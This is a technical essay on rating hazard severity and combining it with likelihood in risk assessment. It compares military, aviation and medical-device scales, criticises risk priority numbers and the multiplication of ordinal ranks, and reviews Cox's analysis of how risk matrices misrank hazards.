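A severity level describes how bad a harm is. An analyst can choose one without counting errors or opportunities for error, so people often call severity the easier half of a risk rating. The consultancy Emergo by UL (2021) advises medical device companies to base risk management largely on the possible harm, because their estimates of how often people err are unlikely to be accurate. However, it has the impression that companies' rules for rating severity also vary widely.

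### Three scales and their boundaries

The US military standard, MIL-STD-882E, has four severity categories. A mishap belongs in a category if it could have any one of the results listed for that category.

| Category | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
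| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | At least one lost work day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Less than $100,000 |

One death, a hundred deaths and the loss of a $10 million aircraft with nobody aboard are all classed as catastrophic. An accident that puts two people in hospital for a week is marginal if both recover fully, but the same injuries to three people are critical. Environmental damage that is moderate but irreversible fits no category.

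The money column also overlaps with the injury column, because the standard's definition of monetary loss includes the cost of injuries, clean-up and known fines. If those two hospital stays cost more than $1 million, the accident is rated critical. The 2012 edition raised the dollar values, so some losses moved down a category. A U.S. Army risk matrix archived in 2013 uses the same words with different limits, so a loss of $50,000 is "marginal" on the Army's scale but "negligible" on the Department of Defense's.

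Aviation and medicine commonly use five severity levels. The table below compares an example from *Doc 9859* (2018), the safety manual of the UN aviation agency ICAO, with one from the guidance on risk management for medical devices by ISO (2020), the international standards body.

| ICAO, aviation | ISO, medical devices |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, aircraft or equipment destroyed | Catastrophic: death |
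| Hazardous: serious injury, major equipment damage, a large reduction in safety margins, or staff too strained to be relied on | Critical: permanent impairment or irreversible injury |
| Major: injury, a serious incident, or a significant reduction in safety margins | Serious: injury or impairment that requires medical or surgical intervention |
| Minor: nuisance, operating limitations, use of emergency procedures, or a minor incident | Minor: temporary injury or impairment that requires no intervention |
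| Negligible: few consequences | Negligible: inconvenience or temporary discomfort |

The aviation scale has no level for a single death, which is worse than a serious injury but less severe than multiple deaths. A later ICAO guide includes an alternative scale that puts a single death one level below multiple deaths. On that scale, "negligible" is the second-lowest level and includes injuries that keep someone off work, which would be "marginal" under the military standard.

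ISO's scale covers only harm to people, and its difficult cases concern whether the harm is permanent. A small permanent scar is critical because it is irreversible, while an injury that puts a patient in intensive care for three weeks is only serious if the patient recovers fully. ISO lets manufacturers define their own levels, as long as they justify and record them.

The aviation scale also rates conditions in which nobody has been hurt. A large reduction in safety margins matters because it makes an accident more likely, so an analyst who calls it "hazardous" has already included a probability in the severity rating.

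### One needlestick, several harms

The same needlestick injury could receive any of ISO's five severity levels, depending on how far the analyst follows its consequences. A nurse who pricks a finger on a used needle will feel pain and may bleed a little. The wound may also become infected, and in rare cases the infection leads to amputation, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or death. Emergo by UL traces a path from the injury to death through seven further events: the needle was contaminated, the wound became infected, medical attention came late, antibiotics failed, surgery failed, the infection spread through the body, and treatment for sepsis failed.

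An analyst might rate the worst credible harm, meaning the most severe outcome they consider believable, or the most likely harm. For the needlestick, the first rule might give death and the second pain. The most likely result of many errors is no harm, so "most likely harm" has to mean the most likely of the harmful outcomes, or analysts would rate those errors as harmless.

Two of Emergo by UL's clients rated severity in opposite ways. One, which was developing a device for lumbar punctures, rated practically every use error catastrophic because an error could introduce contaminants into the spinal fluid and cause bacterial meningitis. The other, which was developing a cardiac therapy device, gave errors low ratings because it assumed that medical treatment would stop the harm from getting worse. Doctors can treat meningitis too, so the first company might have given much lower ratings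 if it had made the same assumption.

ICAO combines the two rules by defining severity as the harm that "might reasonably be expected" but telling analysts to take into account "the worst foreseeable situation". One analyst could cite the definition to rate the needlestick as an infection, and another the instruction to rate it as a death.

Some companies limit the chain to two further events. For the needlestick, these are a contaminated needle and an infected wound, so the harm is an infection. If a company counts the needlestick as the first of the two, the chain stops at the contaminated needle, before anyone is ill. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the chain. One who treats contamination and infection as a single event will get a step further. Emergo by UL considers a fixed procedure better than letting each team decide, even if the cut-off looks arbitrary.

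ISO's guidance states that severity levels should not include any element of probability, and definitions such as "results in death" meet that requirement. But under any of these rules, an analyst assigning an error to a level still has to decide which outcomes are likely enough to consider. The military wording, "could result in", sets no lower limit on that likelihood.

That judgement is difficult for a long chain. If each of the seven events had a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one had happened, one needlestick in 10 million would end in death. But late treatment gives an infection time to spread, which makes the later failures more likely. If the last five events each had a 1 in 2 chance, the chance of death would be 1 in 3,200. Some chains are much shorter. For example, a needle that carries HIV can transmit a deadly disease without any failure of antibiotics or surgery.

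### Splitting the chance of harm

Analysts can make this hidden probability explicit. ISO divides the probability of harm into P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2, the probability that the situation leads to harm:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

ISO's example is a damaged wire inside a medical device. The insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off (0.10), and the user turns the device on (0.10) and then removes the cover (0.10). Multiplying the four probabilities gives P1, a 1 in 100,000 chance that the user is exposed to 220 volts. P2, the chance that exposure causes a given harm, is 0.10 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death. Multiplying P1 by P2 gives a 1 in 100 million chance of death. The calculation of P1 assumes that the four events are independent. If the damage made the device malfunction, users would be more likely to open the cover,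 and P1 would be higher.

A human error is often one event in such a sequence, so an analyst who starts from the error can divide the probability there instead:

probability of harm = probability of the error × probability of harm given the error

The second factor then includes everything that has to happen after the error. If people make an error in 1 use out of 100, and the error causes the rated harm 1 time in 1,000, the probability of that harm is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000 uses. The table applies this calculation to the needlestick, using invented figures and the likelihood levels from ISO's example scale.

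| Harm | Severity | Share of needlesticks | Probability per use | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | Negligible | All | 1 in 100 | Frequent |
| Infection that needs treatment | Serious | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Occasional |
| Death | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | Improbable |

When a needle could cause pain, infection or death, an analyst who rates only the most likely harm (pain) or only the worst (death) misses the infection, which may be the best reason to redesign the needle. ISO warns that scenarios other than the most severe and the most probable can be relevant, so it is safer to give each important harm its own row.

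The likelihood in each row must be the likelihood of the harm in that row, not of the error that leads to it. On ISO's scale, any probability of 1 in 1,000 or more is "frequent". Most human error probabilities are at least that high, so an analyst who entered the likelihood of the error would rate most human errors as frequent. In this example, entering it beside "death" would overstate the probability of death by a factor of a million.

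Some practitioners reject the division into P1 and P2. In *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), an online discussion among regulatory professionals, O'Leary calls it "pedagogical and not practical" and points out that the annex describing it creates no requirements. ISO agrees that the division is optional. The objection is strongest for a new device, where an analyst may have data for neither factor and would be multiplying two guesses. Even then, writing the factors separately shows a reviewer which guess matters more.

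If only one factor is known, ISO allows a cautious analyst to set the other to 1. This works when the known probability is so low that the risk is clearly negligible, or so high that the risk clearly needs reducing. Between those extremes, the analyst still needs to estimate the missing factor. If nobody can estimate the probability of harm, ISO uses severity alone.

### What the TER table pairs

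The failure table for the ultrasound robot TER combines the likelihood of the error with the severity of the harm. Guiochet and colleagues gave these ratings to three errors in setting the air pressure:

| Error | Effect | Likelihood of the error | Severity of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the step | The patient waits and may feel stress | Probable | 4, minor |
| Does it before switching on the power supply | Uncontrolled movement that could hurt the operator | Probable | 2, severe |
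| Sets the pressure too high | Uncontrolled movement that could hurt the patient | Occasional | 1, catastrophic |

The analysts understandably found it easier to estimate the likelihood of the error than the likelihood of the harm. Their drawings showed the operator's step and the ways it could go wrong. To estimate the harm, they would also have needed to know how often an operator would miss the reading on the gauge, whether the excess pressure would damage the converters, how the robot would then move and how badly it would injure a patient.

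Reading an error's "occasional" rating as the likelihood of a catastrophic injury assumes that every such error causes one. If only one in 1,000 did, the table would overstate the risk a thousandfold. The overstatement also varies between rows, because two errors could have the same likelihood and severity ratings even if one injures someone half the time and the other once in 1,000 times.

The table also has no place to record some improvements. For the pressure error, the team proposed regulators in front of the muscles. As with a capped air supply, the error would still be possible, and it could still cause a catastrophic injury if the regulator failed. Both ratings would therefore stay the same, even though the risk would fall, perhaps greatly. A separate column for the probability of harm given the error would show this reduction.

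The severity ratings do not follow one rule either. For excess pressure, the analysts traced the consequences through damaged converters and uncontrolled movement to the worst outcome. For the omitted step, they stopped at a delay for the patient. That delay could be fatal in an emergency, so "minor" may understate the omission's severity, which might also be catastrophic under a rule that rates the worst credible outcome.

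### Errors that do harm only in sum

A row in a failure table usually describes one error on one occasion. In its 2024 draft guidance *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses*, which mainly covers drugs combined with devices, FDA asks companies to consider the same error recurring in later uses. A series of wrong doses may significantly affect a patient even when a single one does not.

The error rate alone is not enough to estimate this risk. Suppose patients make a dosing error in 1 injection out of 100, and five errors in a row cause harm. If the errors are random, the chance that any particular five injections all go wrong is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. If the error rate is the same but arises because 1 patient in 100 has misunderstood the instructions and errs every time, 1 patient in 100 comes to harm.

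Severity levels can't be added up, because an ordinal scale does not define how many minor harms equal a serious one. ICAO (2024) describes an aviation method that gives each event a numerical risk value, so that an organisation can total the values and watch for a rise over time. The total could reveal a trend across an airline or a hospital, but someone would also have to link the records by patient to find one who received five wrong doses.

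### Whether severity is easier to judge

Classifying the severity of an already identified harm is often easy. Death is catastrophic on ISO's scale, for example, and analysts can classify it without counting errors. Engineers can also learn about severity from a few measurements, such as the greatest force a robot can apply, whereas they might need thousands of trials to show that an error is rare. Choosing which harm to rate is harder because the choice depends on a probability for which analysts often have no data.

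Telling everyone to rate the worst outcome, or the most credible one, does not guarantee consistent ratings. *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* (Karanikas and Kaspers, 2016) reports a study at a large European airline in which 10 experienced accident investigators assessed 12 real events. Their agreement on the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level of each event was low to moderate. The study does not show whether severity is harder to judge than likelihood, which would require separate ratings of both for the same events.

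Some disagreement may also come from what the raters want. ICAO lists "reverse engineering" among the faults inspectors often find, where staff adjust definitions or data until a risk falls in the zone that requires no action. A related mistake is to consider only a harmless consequence when a worse one could realistically occur. ICAO recommends detailed definitions and ratings by a team that includes operational staff. Writing the harm beside the level would also help. If one analyst writes "serious: infection that needs antibiotics" and another writes "catastrophic: fatal sepsis", a reviewer can see that they have traced the consequences of the needlestick to different points and ask them to agree on where to stop.

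## Combining likelihood and severity ratings

Analysts usually combine the likelihood and severity levels in each row of a failure table into a single rating before anyone decides whether the risk is acceptable. They either look up the pair in a risk matrix, a table with a rating for every combination, or give each level a number and multiply the two.

### The military matrix and what a rating triggers

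This is the Department of Defense's matrix from MIL-STD-882E:

| Likelihood | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
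| F Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Each cell has a code that combines the severity number and the likelihood letter. An "occasional" mishap that could kill someone has the code 1C and is high risk. A "remote" mishap that could make someone miss a day's work has the code 3D and is medium risk. Programmes must use this matrix unless they have formal approval for a tailored version.

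The rating determines who may accept the risk. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems, requires the appropriate official to accept each known risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to it. The senior acquisition executive of the service or agency accepts high risks, an official at the level of program executive officer accepts serious risks, and the program manager accepts medium and low risks. A representative of the future users must also formally agree before the official accepts a high or serious risk.

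The line between serious and medium matters more than the line between medium and low. If analysts move a catastrophic mishap from "remote" to "improbable", its rating falls from serious to medium, and the program manager can accept the risk without the users' formal agreement.

Entering the likelihood of the error instead of the likelihood of the harm can also change which official must accept the risk. The TER analysts rated setting the air pressure too high as "occasional" and "catastrophic". Under the military definitions, those ratings would give a code of 1C, a high risk. But the analysts rated the likelihood of the error, not of a death. If the error had a probability of 0.005 and one such error in 1,000 killed a patient, the probability of death would be 5 in a million. That is "remote", so the code would be 1D, a serious risk.

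Matrix cells can also contain something other than words. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* lists several options, including a score from 1 to 20, a class from A to D and an expected rate of harm, such as 5.4 "Fatalities and Weighted Injuries" a year. Only the expected rates let an analyst add values or compare them as ratios.

### The risk priority number and its successor

The car industry's version of FMECA traditionally used multiplication. As Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019) explain in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers in Failure Modes, Effects*, the analyst ranks each failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence (O), severity (S) and detection (D), and calculates a risk priority number (RPN):

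RPN = O × S × D

A high detection rank means poor detection, so a failure ranked 10 will probably go unnoticed until it has its effect. The resulting risk priority number (RPN) lies between 1 and 1,000. A failure table can have hundreds of rows, and teams typically start with the highest RPN and work down until they run out of time or money. Some customers demand action on every row with an RPN above a threshold.

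Very different problems can have the same RPN. In *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, Barsalou (2022) compares two failures with an RPN of 120. One threatens life but has excellent detection (S = 10, O = 6, D = 2). Customers would barely notice the other, but there is little or no means of detecting it (S = 2, O = 6, D = 10).

The scale is also uneven. Only 12% of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN, and the highest value below 1,000 is 900. One more point of severity adds 64 to the RPN if occurrence and detection are both 8, but only 1 if both are 1. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed" for these reasons and because it treats ranks as quantities.

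Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, also objects that a good detection rank can greatly reduce the RPN without reducing the hazard. This is only partly right, because detection does reduce the chance of harm if someone notices the failure in time and acts, as when an assistant reads the gauge on TER and turns the pressure down. The problem is that the formula treats a one-point improvement in detection like a one-point improvement in severity, whatever either point represents.

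In June 2019, AIAG (2019), the American car industry's standards group, announced a joint handbook with its German counterpart, VDA. The handbook replaced the RPN with Action Priority, a set of tables in which the team looks up the three ranks. The tables give the most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. According to Barsalou, the three possible results have these consequences:

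- **High:** the team must improve the design or process, or record a strong justification for leaving it alone.
- **Medium:** the team should take action or record why the current measures are enough.
- **Low:** the team need not do anything further.

Of the two failures with an RPN of 120, the life-threatening one is now rated high and the one that customers barely notice is rated low.

The change was only a partial break with earlier practice. Quality Digest (2020) notes that the old approach already required attention for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its RPN. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another car industry standard, also introduced Action Priority but still lets teams use the RPN.

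Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of the three ranks to see whether the new tables would change teams' workload. Teams that acted on both high and medium priorities would take about as many actions as teams that acted on every RPN of 100 or more, while teams that acted only on high priorities would take fewer. In real failure tables, which the simulation did not use, some ranks are more common than others, so a company's workload might change differently.

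### Why an order does not allow multiplication

The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual classification of measurement scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He distinguished four types by what their numbers represent and by how those numbers can be changed without losing information.

| Scale | What the numbers represent | Example | Changes that lose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
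| Nominal | Same or different | Football players' numbers | Any exchange of labels |
| Ordinal | Also greater or less | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order |
| Interval | Also equal differences | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant |
| Ratio | Also equal ratios | Weight | Multiplying by a positive constant |

According to Stevens, a scale is not even an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes its values. Likelihood levels are ordinal by this test, because an analyst would choose the same word for the same error whether the levels were numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25.

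Multiplying ordinal numbers can give a ranking that depends on the choice of labels. Suppose that a likelihood scale has four levels, numbered 1 to 4. Hazard A has likelihood 4 and severity 2, and hazard B has 3 for both. If the team relabels the top likelihood level 5, the order of the levels stays the same, but the ranking of the hazards reverses:

| Hazard | Score with top level 4 | Score with top level 5 |
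|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 2 = 8 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| B | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Neither hazard has changed. B scored higher than A only because the top level was numbered 4. Adding the ranks has the same weakness, since both hazards total 6 with the original labels, but A totals 7 and B totals 6 with the new ones.

The order of the ratings is enough to rank some pairs of hazards. If one hazard is at least as likely and at least as severe as another, and worse on at least one of the two, it ranks higher whatever positive numbers the team assigns to the ratings, as long as they keep the order. The choice of numbers can change the ranking when one hazard is more likely and the other is more severe, and teams most need help with these comparisons.

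Real scales differ in their numbering far more than this example does. Krisper lists several ways of numbering the same five words, including 1 to 5, 0 to 4, 5 to 1, −2 to 2, and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. If a likelihood scale starts at 0, a catastrophic harm at the lowest likelihood scores 0, the same as a negligible one. If both scales run from −2 to 2, the least likely and least severe hazard scores 4, the same as the most likely and most severe. TER's severity scale runs from 5 for negligible to 1 for catastrophic. If these ranks were multiplied by a likelihood rank that rises to 5 for "frequent", a frequent negligible harm would score 25 and a frequent catastrophic one only 5.

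Stevens wrote that, strictly speaking, researchers should not calculate means from ordinal data, but he allowed the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often gives useful results. The error depends on how unequal the steps are. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use Stevens's classification, including designers of statistical software, ignore long-standing criticisms and later developments in data analysis. The relabelling example does not depend on that dispute, because anyone can check its arithmetic.

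### When ranks work like logarithms

Defenders of scoring can reply that the ranks are more than an order. If each likelihood level is ten times as probable as the one below it, the rank is a logarithm of the probability, apart from a constant. If each severity level is also ten times as bad as the one below, the same is true of severity. Multiplying two quantities means adding their logarithms:

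log(probability × harm) = log(probability) + log(harm)

When each level on both scales is ten times the one below it, the analyst should add the ranks rather than multiply them. Suppose hazard A is ranked 4 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and hazard B is ranked 3 for both. A is ten times as likely as B but one-tenth as severe, so their expected harm is equal. Their ranks both sum to 6, but the products are 8 and 9. The team also cannot relabel the top likelihood level from 4 to 5, because that would make it a hundred times as probable as level 3 instead of ten times.

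Some standards add the ratings. According to Ciani and colleagues, the 2018 edition of the international FMECA standard, IEC 60812, includes an alternative RPN that adds the three ranks, for use when each factor can be rated on a logarithmic scale. Ciani and colleagues consider its many ties a drawback because up to 75 combinations of ranks share one value, compared with 24 for the ordinary RPN. But if all three scales are logarithmic with the same step, combinations with equal totals have equal risk and should tie.

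The steps must be the same size on every scale. If one severity level represents a hundredfold increase in harm and one likelihood level represents a tenfold increase in probability, each severity level has to count double.

Common scales only partly meet these conditions. In the military standard, the boundaries between the upper likelihood levels are a factor of ten apart, as are the dollar limits for severity, but "remote" spans a factor of 1,000. On Dieter's occurrence scale, which Anderson reprints, moving up one rank can multiply the rate by as much as 10 or as little as 1.5. Severity scales usually have more difficulty meeting the conditions. Krisper notes that the FMEA severity scale combines annoyance, loss of secondary functions, loss of primary functions and danger to people in one list. Nobody has defined how many annoyed customers equal one injured customer, so the ranks cannot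 be logarithms of a single quantity.

Even a scale designed to be logarithmic can leave the analyst unsure which rank to choose. The car safety standard ISO 26262 adds ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, and the total determines how strict the development requirements are. In its examples for exposure, one rank covers situations that occur a few times a year, and the next covers those that occur once a month or more. Krisper asks where a situation that occurs six times a year belongs. Choosing the lower rank can move a product down one class of requirements, which Krisper says halves the development effort.

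### The judgement inside a matrix

Looking up a pair of levels avoids the arithmetic, but whoever filled in the matrix had to decide how much likelihood offsets how much severity. The military matrix can be compared with expected losses because its severity categories include dollar limits. These three hazards each have an expected loss of $50,000:

| Loss | Probability | Code | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
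| $10 million | 1 in 200 | 1C | High |
| $1 million | 1 in 20 | 2B | High |
| $100,000 | 1 in 2 | 3A | Serious |

The matrix gives the smallest loss a lower rating than the other two, so it puts more weight on severity than expected loss would. This can be sensible, because a programme may survive many losses of $100,000 more easily than one loss of $10 million, but another organisation could reasonably choose differently.

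The trade-off between death and injury is less definite. A 1 in 2,000 chance of a death is "remote" and a 1 in 20 chance of an injury that causes a lost day of work is "probable", and the matrix rates both risks "serious". If equal ratings mean equal concern, one death counts as much as 100 such injuries. But a 1 in 1 million chance of a death is also "remote" and "serious", so by the same reasoning one death counts as much as 50,000 injuries. The people who approved the matrix may never have considered either ratio.

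Some organisations design their matrices to make certain activities acceptable. *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation*, guidance from the New Zealand government's Digital.govt.nz, says that a risk with the lowest likelihood must be acceptable even if its impact is the most severe. Otherwise, every activity that could have such an impact would exceed the organisation's appetite for risk. The guidance makes senior management responsible for having a matrix in place, which is reasonable because the matrix reflects what the organisation will tolerate.

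A team that adopts an existing matrix also accepts its trade-offs between likelihood and severity. The Action Priority tables, for example, give a low priority to a failure with severity 8 and occurrence 1, even if nobody could detect it. A medical device company might not accept that rule for an injury to a patient. The TER analysts published no rule for deciding which pairs of ratings were acceptable. Stating a rule such as "we treat one permanent injury as seriously as 100 temporary ones" would let doctors and patients challenge the judgement.

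### Why the ratings do not add up

A failure table rates each error separately, but a patient undergoes the whole procedure. Suppose that a procedure has 50 independent steps, each with an error probability just under 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one error is about 5%:

1 − 0.999^50 = 0.049

On the military example scale, an error in any one step is "remote", but an error somewhere in the procedure is "probable", two levels higher. If each error would cause a critical injury, each row is rated 2D, a medium risk that the program manager may accept. The procedure as a whole would be rated 2B, a high risk that only the senior acquisition executive may accept, but no single row shows this.

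An analyst cannot calculate the total from the words alone. Fifty "remote" errors could each have a probability of 1 in a million, and the chance of at least one would then be 1 in 20,000, which is still "remote". Counting the rows at each level does not help, because the count is the same whether the total is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 20.

Dividing a task into smaller steps can also lower its ratings without making it safer. A task with an error probability of 0.005 is "occasional", and if the error would cause a critical injury, the risk is serious. An analyst who divides the task into ten steps, each with a probability of 0.0005, gets ten rows, each rated "remote" with a medium risk, although the person doing the task is just as likely to make a mistake. Two teams can compare their tables only if they have divided the work in similar ways.

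Separate rows also hide dependence between errors. Barsalou mentions a known weakness of FMEA, that it does not consider failures caused by several events occurring together. On TER, an assistant might set the air pressure too high and then misread the gauge that should reveal the mistake. With the probabilities of 0.01 from the THERP example, the chance of both errors is "remote" if they are independent and "occasional" if they are highly dependent. If the two errors together would kill the patient, the risk would be serious in the first case and high in the second, but the separate rows for the two errors would be the same in both.

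Dependence changes the result for the 50-step procedure too. If a tired assistant tends to make several errors in the same examination, fewer than 5% of examinations contain an error, but those that do may contain many. At the extreme, about 1 examination in 1,000 would contain all 50 errors and the rest would contain none. An event tree like the one Bell and Swain used for their reactor could represent these differences, but the analyst would need a probability for each branch.

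## Where risk matrices rank hazards wrongly

A risk matrix can rank two hazards in the wrong order even when the analyst has chosen the right likelihood and severity levels for both. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) explains how this happens by comparing a hazard's rating with its quantitative risk, which is its probability multiplied by the size of its consequence. In a matrix that works well, hazards with higher ratings should also have higher quantitative risk.

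### Ties and reversals

The simplest matrix has two levels on each axis. Suppose probability and consequence both run from 0 to 1, with the boundary between levels at 0.5. A hazard is high risk if both values are above 0.5, low risk if both are below, and medium risk otherwise.

If hazards are spread evenly across this matrix, three in eight pairs share a rating, so an analyst can't tell which hazard is worse. Different ratings are certain to rank a pair correctly only when one hazard is high and the other low, which is the case for one pair in eight. The order is certain there because a high risk has a product of at least 0.25 and a low risk has at most 0.25. Cox estimates that typical matrices correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of random pairs.

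Cox uses the term "range compression" for cases where a matrix gives very different risks the same rating. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel studied matrices in the oil industry, and JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises their work. In one of their examples, the top severity level starts at $20 million, so a loss of $20 million gets the same severity rating as a loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo blowout. Narrower bands reduce the problem but don't remove it. The UK Ministry of Defence points out that if each likelihood and severity band covers a factor of ten, the risk can vary by a factor of 100 within a single cell.

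Reversals occur because cell edges are horizontal and vertical, while hazards with the same product of probability and consequence lie on curves that slope downwards. On the two-by-two matrix, a hazard with probability 0.9 and consequence 0.49 is rated medium, with a product of 0.44. A hazard with probability 0.6 and consequence 0.51 is rated high, but its product is only 0.31.

Krisper repeats an example that Cox and colleagues based on an older edition of the US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both spills are arguably "frequent", but the first is "negligible" and the second at least "marginal", so the first is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. But the first machine spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. The current edition would also give the second machine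 the higher rating. The comparison assumes that harm depends only on total weight, but ten pounds spilled at once could do more damage than the same amount in drips.

Ratings can also misdirect spending, because they leave out what a remedy costs and how much it achieves. Suppose a hospital could prevent one injury a year by spending either $100,000 on an error rated high or $10,000 on an error rated medium. A team that starts with the highest rating would spend ten times as much for the same benefit. Cox concludes that organisations cannot allocate resources effectively using the categories alone.

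### What a sound matrix has to look like

Cox proposed three conditions that a matrix should meet if its ratings are to represent quantitative risk:

- **Weak consistency.** Every hazard with the top rating has a larger product than every hazard with the bottom rating.
- **Betweenness.** A small increase in both probability and consequence cannot move a hazard from the bottom rating to the top one without passing through a rating in between.
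- **Consistent colouring.** Equal products should have equal ratings. No grid can achieve this everywhere, so Cox requires it only for the top and bottom ratings.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 blog post, explains why these conditions leave the designer very little choice. A top-rated cell cannot share an edge with a bottom-rated one, because curves of equal risk cross that edge, so some bottom-rated hazards would be worse than some top-rated ones. A matrix therefore needs at least three ratings. A two-by-two matrix with three ratings still fails betweenness, because a hazard can move diagonally through the centre from low to high.

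Every cell in the lowest likelihood row and the lowest severity column must have the bottom rating, and no cell in the second-lowest row or column may have the top rating. With three ratings, these rules allow only one colouring of a three-by-three grid, which has a single top-rated cell where likelihood and severity are highest, and only one colouring of a four-by-four grid, which has four top-rated cells.

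Under these rules, a hazard at the lowest likelihood level gets the bottom rating, even if its harm is the worst possible, because the product of probability and consequence is tiny when the probability is close enough to zero. But the lowest level also includes larger probabilities. On a three-by-three matrix with equal steps, a hazard with probability 0.3 and the maximum consequence of 1 gets the bottom rating, although its product is 0.3. A hazard with a probability and consequence of 0.35 has a product of only about 0.12 but gets the middle rating. Even a matrix that meets all three conditions can therefore rate a smaller risk one level above a larger one.

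The US Department of Defense's current matrix doesn't follow Cox's colouring, because it rates an "improbable" catastrophe as a medium risk. It does meet the first condition if the analyst uses its example probabilities and dollar limits. Every high risk then has an expected loss of at least $10,000, and every low risk has one below $1,000. The ratings in between are less reliable. A 1 in 500,000 chance of losing $10 million is rated serious, with an expected loss of $20, while a 1 in 2 chance of losing $90,000 is rated only medium, with an expected loss of $45,000. Few organisations would accept more than 2,000 times the expected loss to avoid one large loss, even if they put extra weight on severity.

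### When the worst errors are the rarest

Cox's most serious result concerns hazards whose probability falls as their consequence rises. On the two-by-two matrix, suppose that every hazard follows this rule:

probability = 0.75 − consequence

| Consequence | Probability | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
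| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

No hazard is rated high, because its likelihood and consequence would both have to exceed 0.5 and they add up to only 0.75. A hazard is rated low if its consequence is between 0.25 and 0.5, which puts the product of the two values between 0.125 and 0.141. All other hazards are rated medium and have products below 0.125. Every hazard rated low is therefore a greater risk than every hazard rated medium. Cox describes such a matrix as "worse than useless", since it misorders every pair of one low and one medium hazard, whereas tossing a coin would order about half of them correctly.

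How often a matrix ranks hazards correctly depends on how probability and consequence are related. If the two are unrelated and hazards lie evenly across the matrix, pairs with different ratings are in the right order about 92% of the time. If probability rises with consequence and always equals it, the order is right every time. An analyst therefore needs some idea of how the hazards are distributed before relying on the ratings.

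Safety work tends to produce the harmful pattern, in which more severe errors are less likely, because designers guard hardest against the errors with the worst effects. They might put an interlock on a control that could kill someone but not on one that could only cause a minor inconvenience. The four rows from TER's 2002 failure table fit this pattern, since the two most severe failures had the lowest likelihood ratings. Four rows are too few to establish a trend, and some of the pattern may come from how the analysts chose their ratings.

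Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in real data. They rated twelve infections that blood transfusions might transmit, using mainly Canadian figures for how common each was among donors. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). For example, HIV was very severe but present in about one donor in a million, while the Epstein–Barr virus was much milder but present in nine out of ten.

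The matrix nevertheless put the real infections in a sensible order, with no low risk exceeding a medium one. The Epstein–Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, while the infections rated low spanned a thousandfold range, from 0.003 to 3. Reversals appeared only after Vatanpour and colleagues used a curve fitted to the data to generate four more hazards. Two of these were rated medium but had calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, lower than that of the TT virus, which was rated low. The calculated risks also depend on judgement, because Vatanpour and colleagues chose the severity scores, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV. The test therefore shows that reversals are possible with realistic hazards, but not that they are common.

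### Design choices that change the order

A matrix's ranking can also change when the hazards stay the same. Thomas and colleagues examined 30 papers from an oil industry database that demonstrated matrices and recommended them as good practice. In five of the papers, level 1 was the worst, and in the rest it was the mildest. When a team multiplies the ranks, this choice can reverse the order of hazards, as relabelling a single level can. On five-level scales, a hazard ranked 4 and 2 scores 8 whichever way the levels are numbered, and one ranked 3 on both scales scores 9. The second hazard is therefore rated the greater risk if 5 is the worst level, but the smaller risk if 1 is the worst.

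Thomas and colleagues then varied the width of the levels. This changed which risks ranked first in most of their set-ups, and a small adjustment could have a large effect. In most of the 30 papers, some red cells also represented less risk than some yellow ones. Primatech notes that process safety, which deals with fires and chemical releases, has no industry or government standard for matrices, so companies design them by intuition.

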